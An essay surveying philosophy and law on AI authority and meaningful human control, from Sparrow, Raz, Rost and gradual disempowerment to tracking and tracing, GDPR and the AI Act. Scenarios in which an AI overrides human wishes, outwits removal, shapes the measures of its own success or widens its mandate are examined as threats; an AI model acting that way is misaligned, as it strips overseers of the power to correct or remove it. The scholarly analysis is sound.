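Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied Pettit's definition to superintelligence. He began with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Much AI safety research tries to make a good outcome more likely by giving machines goodwill towards humanity. Sparrow replied that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A democratic government also has great power, but it has to justify itself to citizens, who can remove it if its reasons fail to convince them. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could outwit any attempt to remove it, so people's only protection would be its goodwill.

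Engineers might try to guarantee that the machine never wants to harm people. Sparrow thinks this would not be enough, because the machine could still harm them if it wanted to. He overreaches a little here, because if nothing could ever make the machine want to harm people, it is unclear in what sense it could. Sparrow himself says that such a case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He reasonably doubts that anyone could build in such a guarantee.

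Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objected that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God would also have unlimited power over people, who could neither overrule nor remove him, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. Luck then imagined two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In the first, a friendly AI cannot act against humanity's wishes and the attack goes ahead, while in the second the AI can and prevents it. Luck argued that the second future is plainly better, and that people should therefore want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

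This shows that non-domination is not the only thing that matters. Sparrow can accept that, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet. But Luck's comparison assumes that the AI would act only for the right reasons, which would be the hardest fact to establish. God is good by definition, whereas a company would have built the AI, and people would have to find out whether its reasons were right. Luck is not particularly confident that they would be.

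### Authority as a service

The strongest case for obeying an AI comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. The authority doesn't have to be human. Fishermen, for instance, have reason not to deplete fish stocks. If their own estimates would lead them to overfish, and an AI system sets quotas that keep the stocks healthy, they do better by obeying it, even if they don't understand its model of the ocean.

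But Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The fishermen can do this by keeping a record of their catches. *Authority and Expertise* makes a related argument that an expert's directives lose their point if working out what they require is no easier for people than assessing the underlying reasons themselves. In a society where people disagree deeply, citizens may also have reason to trust different experts, in which case no expert has authority over all of them.

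People already obey institutions that few of them understand. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such delegation works because outsiders can still judge the results. This is a reply to the objection that it may seem inconsistent to accept these institutions but reject a more competent machine. Most voters could not describe how a central bank sets interest rates, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors with help from staff economists, and replace them. A constitutional court can strike down a law that a majority wanted, and a judge's opinion may run to 200 pages, but a diligent reader can follow it because judge and reader think in broadly the same way.

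This reply leaves room for some AI authority. If a legislature may let a committee of economists set interest rates, it could in principle let an AI system do so, as long as it could check the results and take the power back. Checking the results gets harder as the system's reach and ability grow. An AI that ran most of the economy would change conditions so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its success, and shape those measurements. Eventually, Rost argues, only the AI might be able to tell whether a statistic still captured what people cared about. Its record could not then establish its authority, because people would need the AI to interpret that record.

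### Rost's six tests

Rost tested this worry on a favourable case. He imagined one superintelligent system with a narrow mandate, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. He assumed that the system tries to do its job, so the failures he found do not depend on it being hostile. He then judged the arrangement on six dimensions, having first tried each one on an existing institution.

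| Dimension | What people must be able to do | Existing comparison | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Accept its authority for reasons they can follow | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | See its reasons, make it answer, impose sanctions | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Correct it, restrict it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
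| Non-domination | Contest and direct what it does | European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Confine it to tasks that lower levels of government cannot manage | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails, but institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Carry on governing if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but institutions might repair it |

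Legitimacy fails if a system's reasoning involves steps that no human mind could follow, even when the method is disclosed. Rost expects such steps in a system whose whole value lies in thinking as people cannot. The sentencing program COMPAS, by contrast, is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret, so disclosure would solve the problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use its scores as advice, with a warning about their limits, but not to let the scores decide a sentence. Non-domination fails because the gap in ability is itself the source of the domination, so replacing officials or rewriting the mandate would not end it.

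Rost is more hopeful about the other two failures. A narrow mandate tends to widen, because legislatures see good results and give the system more authority, or because it oversteps in a crisis and people are grateful afterwards. Independent courts could enforce the mandate's limits, but existing safeguards of this kind are weak. When twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on collective action in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but gave lack of support among governments as the reason. To avoid depending on a single system that might break down, a state could use several AI systems that check one another.

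His most useful finding is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination can all fail at once, because each relies on people being able to evaluate the system independently. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders, so one weak check does not make the others fail. But if the treaty system accuses a country of cheating, citizens who ask for its reasons cannot follow them, legislators who question it cannot judge the answers, and the accused country cannot show where the system went wrong.

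The result follows partly from the definitions. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so we should expect the checks to fail at that point. He replies to a similar objection that his tests yield different results for different existing institutions, so they are not designed to reject every authority. That is fair, but it does not establish where superintelligence would open a radical gap. People can often check an answer they could never have found. For example, an inspector can visit a site that the system identifies as hiding a country's missiles. Rost himself suggests restricting such an authority to fields where people can judge it by its outcomes, which would exclude deciding how much one generation should sacrifice for the next.

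### Losing influence by consent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their society through many ordinary decisions to let AI do a job, without anyone appointing a superintelligent ruler. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and economies need workers and consumers. In the United States, around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on what they earn, account for about 70% of spending.

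If AI does the work more cheaply, the need for human workers disappears. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, so even reluctant managers delegate. Wages shrink, and households' influence over what the economy produces shrinks with them. The state comes to resemble a rentier state, which is funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and can ignore its citizens. People's influence over culture may shrink too, as AI systems produce and select more of what people read and watch.

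Remedies in one area can do damage in another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable throughout, with falling crime and rising GDP, while their votes have less and less influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

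Delegation alone is not disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A ministry that has automated its benefits office has not reached that point if it could rehire its caseworkers, but it is closer once nobody remembers how to do the work.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Yet users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate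 or severe potential for such harm more often than to the average conversation. This evidence is about private life, especially relationships, and not directly about political power. But it suggests that customer satisfaction is not a reliable sign of whether people are handing over too much of their judgement.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the theory of gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance. He objects that its feedback loops only make things worse, as if a society would slide towards catastrophe without strikes, new parties or serious conflict. He is right that the scenario is a poor forecast if it assumes passivity. But resistance needs leverage, which strikers and mutineers have because employers need workers and governments need soldiers. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe removes that leverage, so Jedlička's objection is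 most reassuring about the early stages, when people could still undo what they had delegated.

### Which humans

If human control meant only that some human is in charge, a dictator with an obedient AI army would satisfy it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines "disenfranchisement" as humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. By his definition, humanity keeps that influence even if a single dictator's whims decide everything, so avoiding disenfranchisement is far too weak a requirement.

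Making AI easier to control could even increase this danger, because it could give a tyrant machines that obey every order. Until now every tyrant has needed police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that automating the security forces removes that check.

Private companies raise a milder version of the problem. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) observes that these companies already set rules for speech and access on a massive scale, often outside the institutions the public recognises as having authority. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) asks on what basis AI laboratories consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. A company's board would still have to answer that question even if it had perfect control over its model.

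Two arguments against machine rule, Estlund's question and Pettit's objection to masters, apply to a chief executive as much as to a computer. Pettit holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally. Control over AI that governs a society should therefore belong to the people it governs, through institutions in which they can challenge its decisions and withdraw its powers. This is hard to achieve even within one country. A superintelligence built in California would also affect people in Kenya, who have no vote there, and nobody has yet designed an institution that would give them an equal share of control.

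### Bad rulers and good machines

The hardest case for human authority is a country with terrible human rulers. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, believes that ignorant and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. He accepts that expertise gives nobody a right to rule, but says incompetent people have no right to rule others either. Whether or not that justifies taking away anyone's vote, it plainly applies to tyrants. A murderous dictator has no claim to obedience just because he is human, and Bales notes that a dictator losing control to AI would be quite different from a democracy losing it.

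The best reason to prefer even a bad human ruler to a machine is that people can recover from bad human rule. Dictators die, their soldiers desert, and regimes that cannot feed anyone tend to collapse. A machine that turned out to govern badly might have none of these weaknesses. But this does little to console a prisoner who will not live to see the regime fall. If the choice really were between her jailers and a machine that everyone had good grounds to trust, insisting on human rule would be cruel.

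Such a choice is unlikely to arise. People would have to know that the AI was good before they gave it power they could not take back, and a dictator would hardly replace himself with one. A democracy with mediocre ministers would do better to publish the AI's recommendations and require ministers to explain in public whenever they depart from them. Voters would then get much of the benefit of the AI's knowledge and keep the power to dismiss whoever decides. Anyone who defends human authority has to accept that ministers will sometimes ignore good advice, for instance in an epidemic, and that people will die who would have lived if the AI had been in charge.

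## What makes human control meaningful

A minister who is allowed to reject an AI system's recommendation formally has the final say. But her actual control over the result depends on whether she understands what the system can do and whether the result would change if there were good reason to change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed these two conditions into an influential philosophical account of meaningful human control, which engineers have since tried to put into practice.

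### Guidance control

The account starts from a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The person at the button has very little of these, so even if a government passed a law making them responsible for every shot, a conviction would be unfair and hard to obtain. People need the right kind of control before anyone can fairly hold them responsible.

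To find out what kind that is, they turned to the debate about free will. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape the ordinary causes of behaviour. Machines have no such power, so on that view handing a decision to a machine would end anyone's responsibility for it. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action with ordinary causes if the right kind of process produced it. This allows responsible delegation, because people can design the process.

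Two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, called the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it over an action if two things are true of the mechanism that leads to the action, such as her deliberation:

- The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it.
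- The mechanism is her own. She has taken responsibility for it.

An agoraphobic man may know that he should go out and help an injured stranger in the street, yet be unable to. The mechanism that produces his actions does not respond to the reason he recognises, so he lacks guidance control. A brainwashed woman's mechanism may respond to reasons very well, but it is not her own. To take responsibility for a mechanism, a person must see that her choices affect the world and that others may judge her for it, and she must have evidence for both beliefs. Even someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can take responsibility for that method, since she knows the result is random and can't blame the coin.

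Fischer and Ravizza were describing the workings of a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to everything through which a person acts, including instruments, software and other people. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon acts partly through the weapon, so the conditions apply to the commander and the weapon together. For the same reason, the "system" in their account is more than a machine. For a self-driving car, it also includes the driver, the road and the traffic laws.

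### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware separate people from its effects.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a belief must track the truth to count as knowledge, meaning that you would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Suppose rain stops play in the Wimbledon final and the broadcaster shows last year's final instead. You think you are watching this year's match, see Federer reach match point, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. Federer then wins this year's match too. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but Nozick denied that it is knowledge, because you would have believed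 the same thing if Federer had lost.

A weapon must pass a similar test in two ways. It must detect any children at the target, and report none if there are none. Its behaviour must also change if the commander's moral reasons change, for instance because the people at the target turn out to be armed fighters. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

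Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without error, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests for this kind of failure in driving models that process both images and language. It checks whether a model's decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons, without needing access to the model's inner workings. This is the right sort of test, although a model could pass it and still rely on an irrelevant feature in situations the testers did not think of.

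The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. They may belong to the operator, the designers or the legislators who wrote the traffic code. They may also be bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard the weapon as under her control, which is why she is guilty. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for the good use of such systems.

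Ownership becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have "legitimate moral reactions" towards them because of those effects and their own role.

At least one person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that any misuse is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

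An operator may be responsible because of something he did or neglected earlier, just as a drunk driver's responsibility goes back to his first drink. Airline pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in an emergency, when there is no time to think. Their duty is to make sure before the flight, or have someone check for them, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. The designers must make such checks possible. Tracing identifies who is to blame after a crash, but it also requires someone who knows enough, and feels responsible enough, to prevent one.

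### Braking now and arriving safely

A driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home to be rested for work. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action in time, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and more general, such as the plan to arrive safely. Traffic psychologists had already distinguished a driver's steering, manoeuvres and route planning, but this scale also includes other people's reasons, such as the laws and norms of a society.

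The scale has practical uses for engineers. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly. The car satisfies the tracking condition in this respect if it changes lanes in a way that driver considers smooth.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. Tesla argued that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly, despite repeated warnings. The car did track his proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it did not track his distal intention to arrive alive, because it neither detected the lorry nor slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored the warnings. Baum and colleagues write that proximal tracking can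 be impeccable while distal tracking fails, a problem they consider even more acute for AI agents.

Tracing was doubtful in that crash too, because the driver may have had little training in using the system and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him. But either condition can fail while the other holds. Take a car with an assistance mode that steers, keeps its distance and brakes on motorways while the driver watches the road.

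Suppose the driver is an engineer who helped build the system. She knows that its cameras can miss a pale lorry against a bright sky, that her attention will drift on a long journey, and that people would rightly blame her for a crash, but she switches the mode on anyway. Her mind wanders, and a lorry crosses in front of the car. The tracing condition is met because responsibility leads back to her, but the tracking condition fails because neither she nor the car responds to the overwhelming reason to brake.

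Now suppose engineers improve the car until it recognises lorries, obeys traffic laws and pulls over when the driver stops paying attention. The buyer accepts responsibility for the car, but the advertising has convinced him that it can drive in any weather. The engineers know that it can't cope with snow, but they hold the buyer responsible for every accident because he agreed to the terms of sale. On a dry road, the car responds to every reason it should. Tracking holds, but no single person both knows the car's limits and accepts responsibility for it, so nobody will think to keep it off the road when it snows.

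Designers must also decide which reasons prevail when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched a car that follows the driver's most immediate intention unless it conflicts with a more distal reason. John passes a wrecked car on his way home and tries to accelerate away. His own car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help the victims, because his legal duty to do so is more distal than his plan to get home. John would hardly feel in control, but the car is still under human control, with the legislators' reasons prevailing over his. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this ranking.

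### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are goals for an engineer, but they offer very little guidance on how to achieve them. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore derived four properties that a design should have. One of their test cases is a hiring system that scores video interviews. It rates applicants for traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

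| Property | What it asks of a design | How the hiring system could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral operating domain | State where the system can work and where it ought to, and keep it within those limits | Nobody has asked whether an employer may judge people by their faces |
| Compatible representations | Give people and the AI matching pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits | The employer and the model mean different things by "teamwork" |
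| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Give responsible people the skill, information, time and power to intervene | A manager signs the shortlist without assessing anyone |
| Explicit links between AI actions and human decisions | Make decision-makers aware of their responsibility and record what they decide | Nobody can connect a rejection with whoever chose the pass mark or the training data |

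The moral operating domain extends an idea from the car industry, where manufacturers specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated system can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the question of where it ought to function. A hammer can work as a weapon, for example, but that is not an acceptable use. Engineers know how to enforce physical limits. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside an area, and flight software can block commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe range. Moral limits are harder to enforce, because people disagree about them and can't easily quantify them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that people must judge when to depart from the limits, and must be free to decide that a task is unsuitable for AI.

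The third property is based on a rule from research on human-machine cooperation: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver with full authority over the car still lacks the ability to prevent a collision if the alarm sounds only a second before it. Similarly, an employer can't use the scores to guide a selection if they arrive after it is over.

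The demand for explicit links is stricter than the original tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required at least one person with the right understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require it of everyone whose decisions about the system have moral implications, and they also want a record that connects each outcome with those decisions. This is an improvement for large organisations, where one well-informed official could otherwise satisfy the condition while hundreds of colleagues made choices without thinking about them.

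Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the case. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Such scores can help compare two designs, but someone still has to decide what score is enough. Calvert also observes that attempts to apply the concept have tended to diverge, which makes it harder to agree on that threshold.

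### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

The tracking condition depends on the word "reason", which has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone notices it. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

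Engineers and philosophers who applied the account had mostly written about people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp used the idea of guidance control to argue that a system must track normative reasons instead. A drug addict has motivating reasons for taking the drug, since he wants the high and believes the drug will produce it. But he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. Responsiveness to reasons can explain this lack of control only if the reasons are those he ought to act on.

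This seems right about the addict, but the commander's unlawful attack is harder to explain. The attack went against the best reasons, so on Veluwenkamp's reading her weapon may seem to have been out of control, even though she was plainly guilty. This problem disappears if control depends on what the commander and her weapon were able to do. She could have recognised that the attack was illegal and held the weapon back, and it would have responded to her command. The addict lacks this ability. A system can therefore be responsive to normative reasons through the people in it, even if they choose to act badly.

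Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different worry with the example of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. If the car tracks only normative reasons, it should apparently refuse, which seems wrong to Kozlovski. Yet it seems fine for the car to refuse if its owner orders it to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Part of the answer is that respect for people's choices about their own lives is itself a normative reason, and it does not extend to destroying a neighbour's flowers. The addict's choice also affects his child, but a spouse or a court is better placed than a car to protect the child's money.

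Veluwenkamp also found a problem with his own reading. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for one person to do something is a reason for everyone. A car that responds to such reasons responds to everyone's reasons, including the driver's and the designer's, so tracking can't show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles make certain reasons theirs. For example, the leader of a research group has a duty of confidentiality because her institution requires it. They admit that this restricts the account to cases where someone occupies a suitable role. Veluwenkamp prefers a simpler solution, in which tracking determines whether the system responds to the right reasons and tracing alone determines who is responsible. Little is lost, because the tracing condition already requires a person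 who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

### Reasons that do not settle the matter

Good reasons may also fail to settle a choice, such as whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Kozlovski, who takes this example from Joseph Raz, calls the problem reasons underdetermination. It could arise when the hiring system compares an experienced applicant with an inventive one. The system would still rank them, perhaps half a point apart, so the manager would see a result even though the choice still had to be made.

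Kozlovski argues that the existing proposals don't solve this. Normative reasons often leave a choice open. A moral operating domain excludes some reasons, but those that remain can still conflict. The scale from proximal to distal reasons looks more promising because it orders them, but a reason's distance from an action does not measure its importance. The firm's need for experience and its need for new ideas are also about equally distal.

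He leaves the solution to future research but describes two ways people make such choices. They may arbitrarily adopt a more precise standard or, as Ruth Chang suggests, commit themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A manager who commits the firm to inventiveness decides what kind of firm it will be, whereas nobody decides this if the software breaks the tie. The objection does not refute the tracking condition, but it is a reason to add that when reasons do not settle a consequential decision, the system should indicate this and leave the choice to a person.

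Kozlovski notes that the tracing condition is also vague, because it does not specify how well someone must understand a system. He discusses a manager who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring system, not knowing that it is biased against black women. The system gives no reasons, so the manager cannot know that he is discriminating or explain why it happened. Kozlovski thinks that explanations would often help in such cases, while Santoni de Sio considers them neither necessary nor sufficient. Santoni de Sio's caution seems justified here, because the firm could have discovered the bias by comparing rejection rates between groups, without understanding any individual score.

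### The many meanings of the phrase

Scott Robbins, another philosopher, examined the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word and concluded that most people use it too narrowly. "Meaningful" can describe the human, since a person needs medical training to be a serious candidate for controlling a system that reads X-rays. It can describe the control, as it did for Article 36. It can also refer to what is meaningful in life. People may want to decide for themselves which films get made, for instance, even if a machine would choose well. The human may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected. Control may cover the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the settings in which people use the system.

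In one collection of images for training a skin cancer detector, 2,436 images had skin colour recorded, and only ten of those showed darker skin. Even a doctor who checks every result can't allow for that gap in the training data unless someone tells her about it.

Robbins also pointed out that a machine could satisfy the tracking condition even if no human was involved in a particular decision, because the condition only requires the machine to respond to human moral reasons. He is right, which is why the account also needs the tracing condition. The ambiguity as a whole is less damaging than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose one meaning, the control that makes people responsible, and control over training data or inputs is often a means to it.

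But this choice leaves out the person affected. A cyclist who meets a human driver at a junction can catch his eye and know that he has seen her. She may have no way to tell whether a driverless car has detected her. The car might respond perfectly to the need to keep her safe, and its maker might accept full responsibility for it, yet she has less control over her own journey than she had with a human driver. Under the account, this is not a loss of meaningful human control, although she might well see it as one.

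### Autonomy without loss of control

Neither condition limits how much a machine may do by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Such a lane would keep a driverless bus away from situations it can't handle. If the bus responds to the reasons that do arise, and an engineer at the bus company knows its limits and accepts responsibility for it, the bus can satisfy both conditions without anyone supervising its braking.

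A driver who has to watch an assisted car constantly may have less control than one whose car needs less supervision. Robbins cites research finding that drivers need 8 to 15 seconds on average to grasp the situation after a signal to take over. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels roughly 250 to 450 metres in that time. The driver is on the loop and has full authority, but he can't take over quickly enough in an emergency. Better automation could give him more control, for example by stopping the car safely when he fails to respond. A rule that demands more supervision can therefore reduce control if it gives people a task they can't perform.

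The same reasoning applies to weapons. Critics such as Peter Asaro insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The military researcher M. Roorda replied that commanders can keep control through careful targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that procedures are enough. A commander would have to know how the weapon's accuracy compares with that of a human-operated one, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could hack it and whether her staff could switch it off at once. Procedures can require her to consider all this without ensuring that she is able to. In 2018, they also thought that robots could not reliably make the distinctions the law requires on an open battlefield. Their account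 permits highly autonomous weapons in principle but would have ruled out most uses at the time.

The bus is easy to control because its lane is simple. When a system does more varied work in less predictable surroundings, someone has to understand in advance how it will behave in situations nobody has seen. People need more of this knowledge as the system needs less moment-to-moment supervision, and a developer who removes the supervisor without having it has lost control of the system.

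The account also permits a court to sentence a defendant without any judge having considered the case, which the argument from dignity forbids. A sentencing system would meet both conditions if it responded to every relevant reason and an official who understood it could answer for its sentences. Anyone who believes that the court owes the defendant a human judgement has to defend that belief on other grounds.

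## What laws ask of human overseers and what overseers manage to do

European law gives people some of the protection that the tracking and tracing conditions leave out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the preamble include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

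The right has wide exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. The person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. This is less than the moral right to a human decision that Susienka defends, because the machine may decide first and a human need only look at the case if someone complains. A benefits claimant who is too ill to complain gets no human judgement.

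### A score that decides

Article 22 applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an organisation might try to escape it by having an employee sign each one. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its business partners made the decisions.

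The Court of Justice held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise nobody would owe OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to check whether German law authorised the scoring.

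The ruling's test is what determines the outcome. It gives no weight to the mere presence of a bank clerk, much as Article 36 gave none to the person at the fire button. But it leaves many cases unclear. For example, it does not specify whether a bank's staff still draw strongly on a score if they depart from it in one case out of ten, or how much thought a clerk must give to an application before the decision becomes hers.

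The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise draft among the member states seemed to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they must settle a text with the European Parliament before Article 22 can change.

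### The overseer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the overseer's side of the matter. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must put the people who oversee it in a position to do five things:

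- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

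The organisation that uses the system must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, they can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

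None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, after the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare ministry that bought its claims system this year could therefore run it for more than three years before its caseworkers benefited from Article 14. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding.

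Article 14 is a good list of what an overseer needs. It covers knowledge of the system and the power to refuse its output, and it acknowledges that people tend to defer to machines. But its safeguard against that deference is weak, because it only requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency. It also sets no standard for results, so a supplier can provide the manual, the warning and the stop button without anyone measuring how many of the system's mistakes overseers notice.

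### Agreeing with the machine

Psychologists have measured this since the 1990s, first in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with only the instruments. The instruments showed the correct information throughout. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two times in three.

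Experts oversee AI better, but still not well enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the scans when the suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

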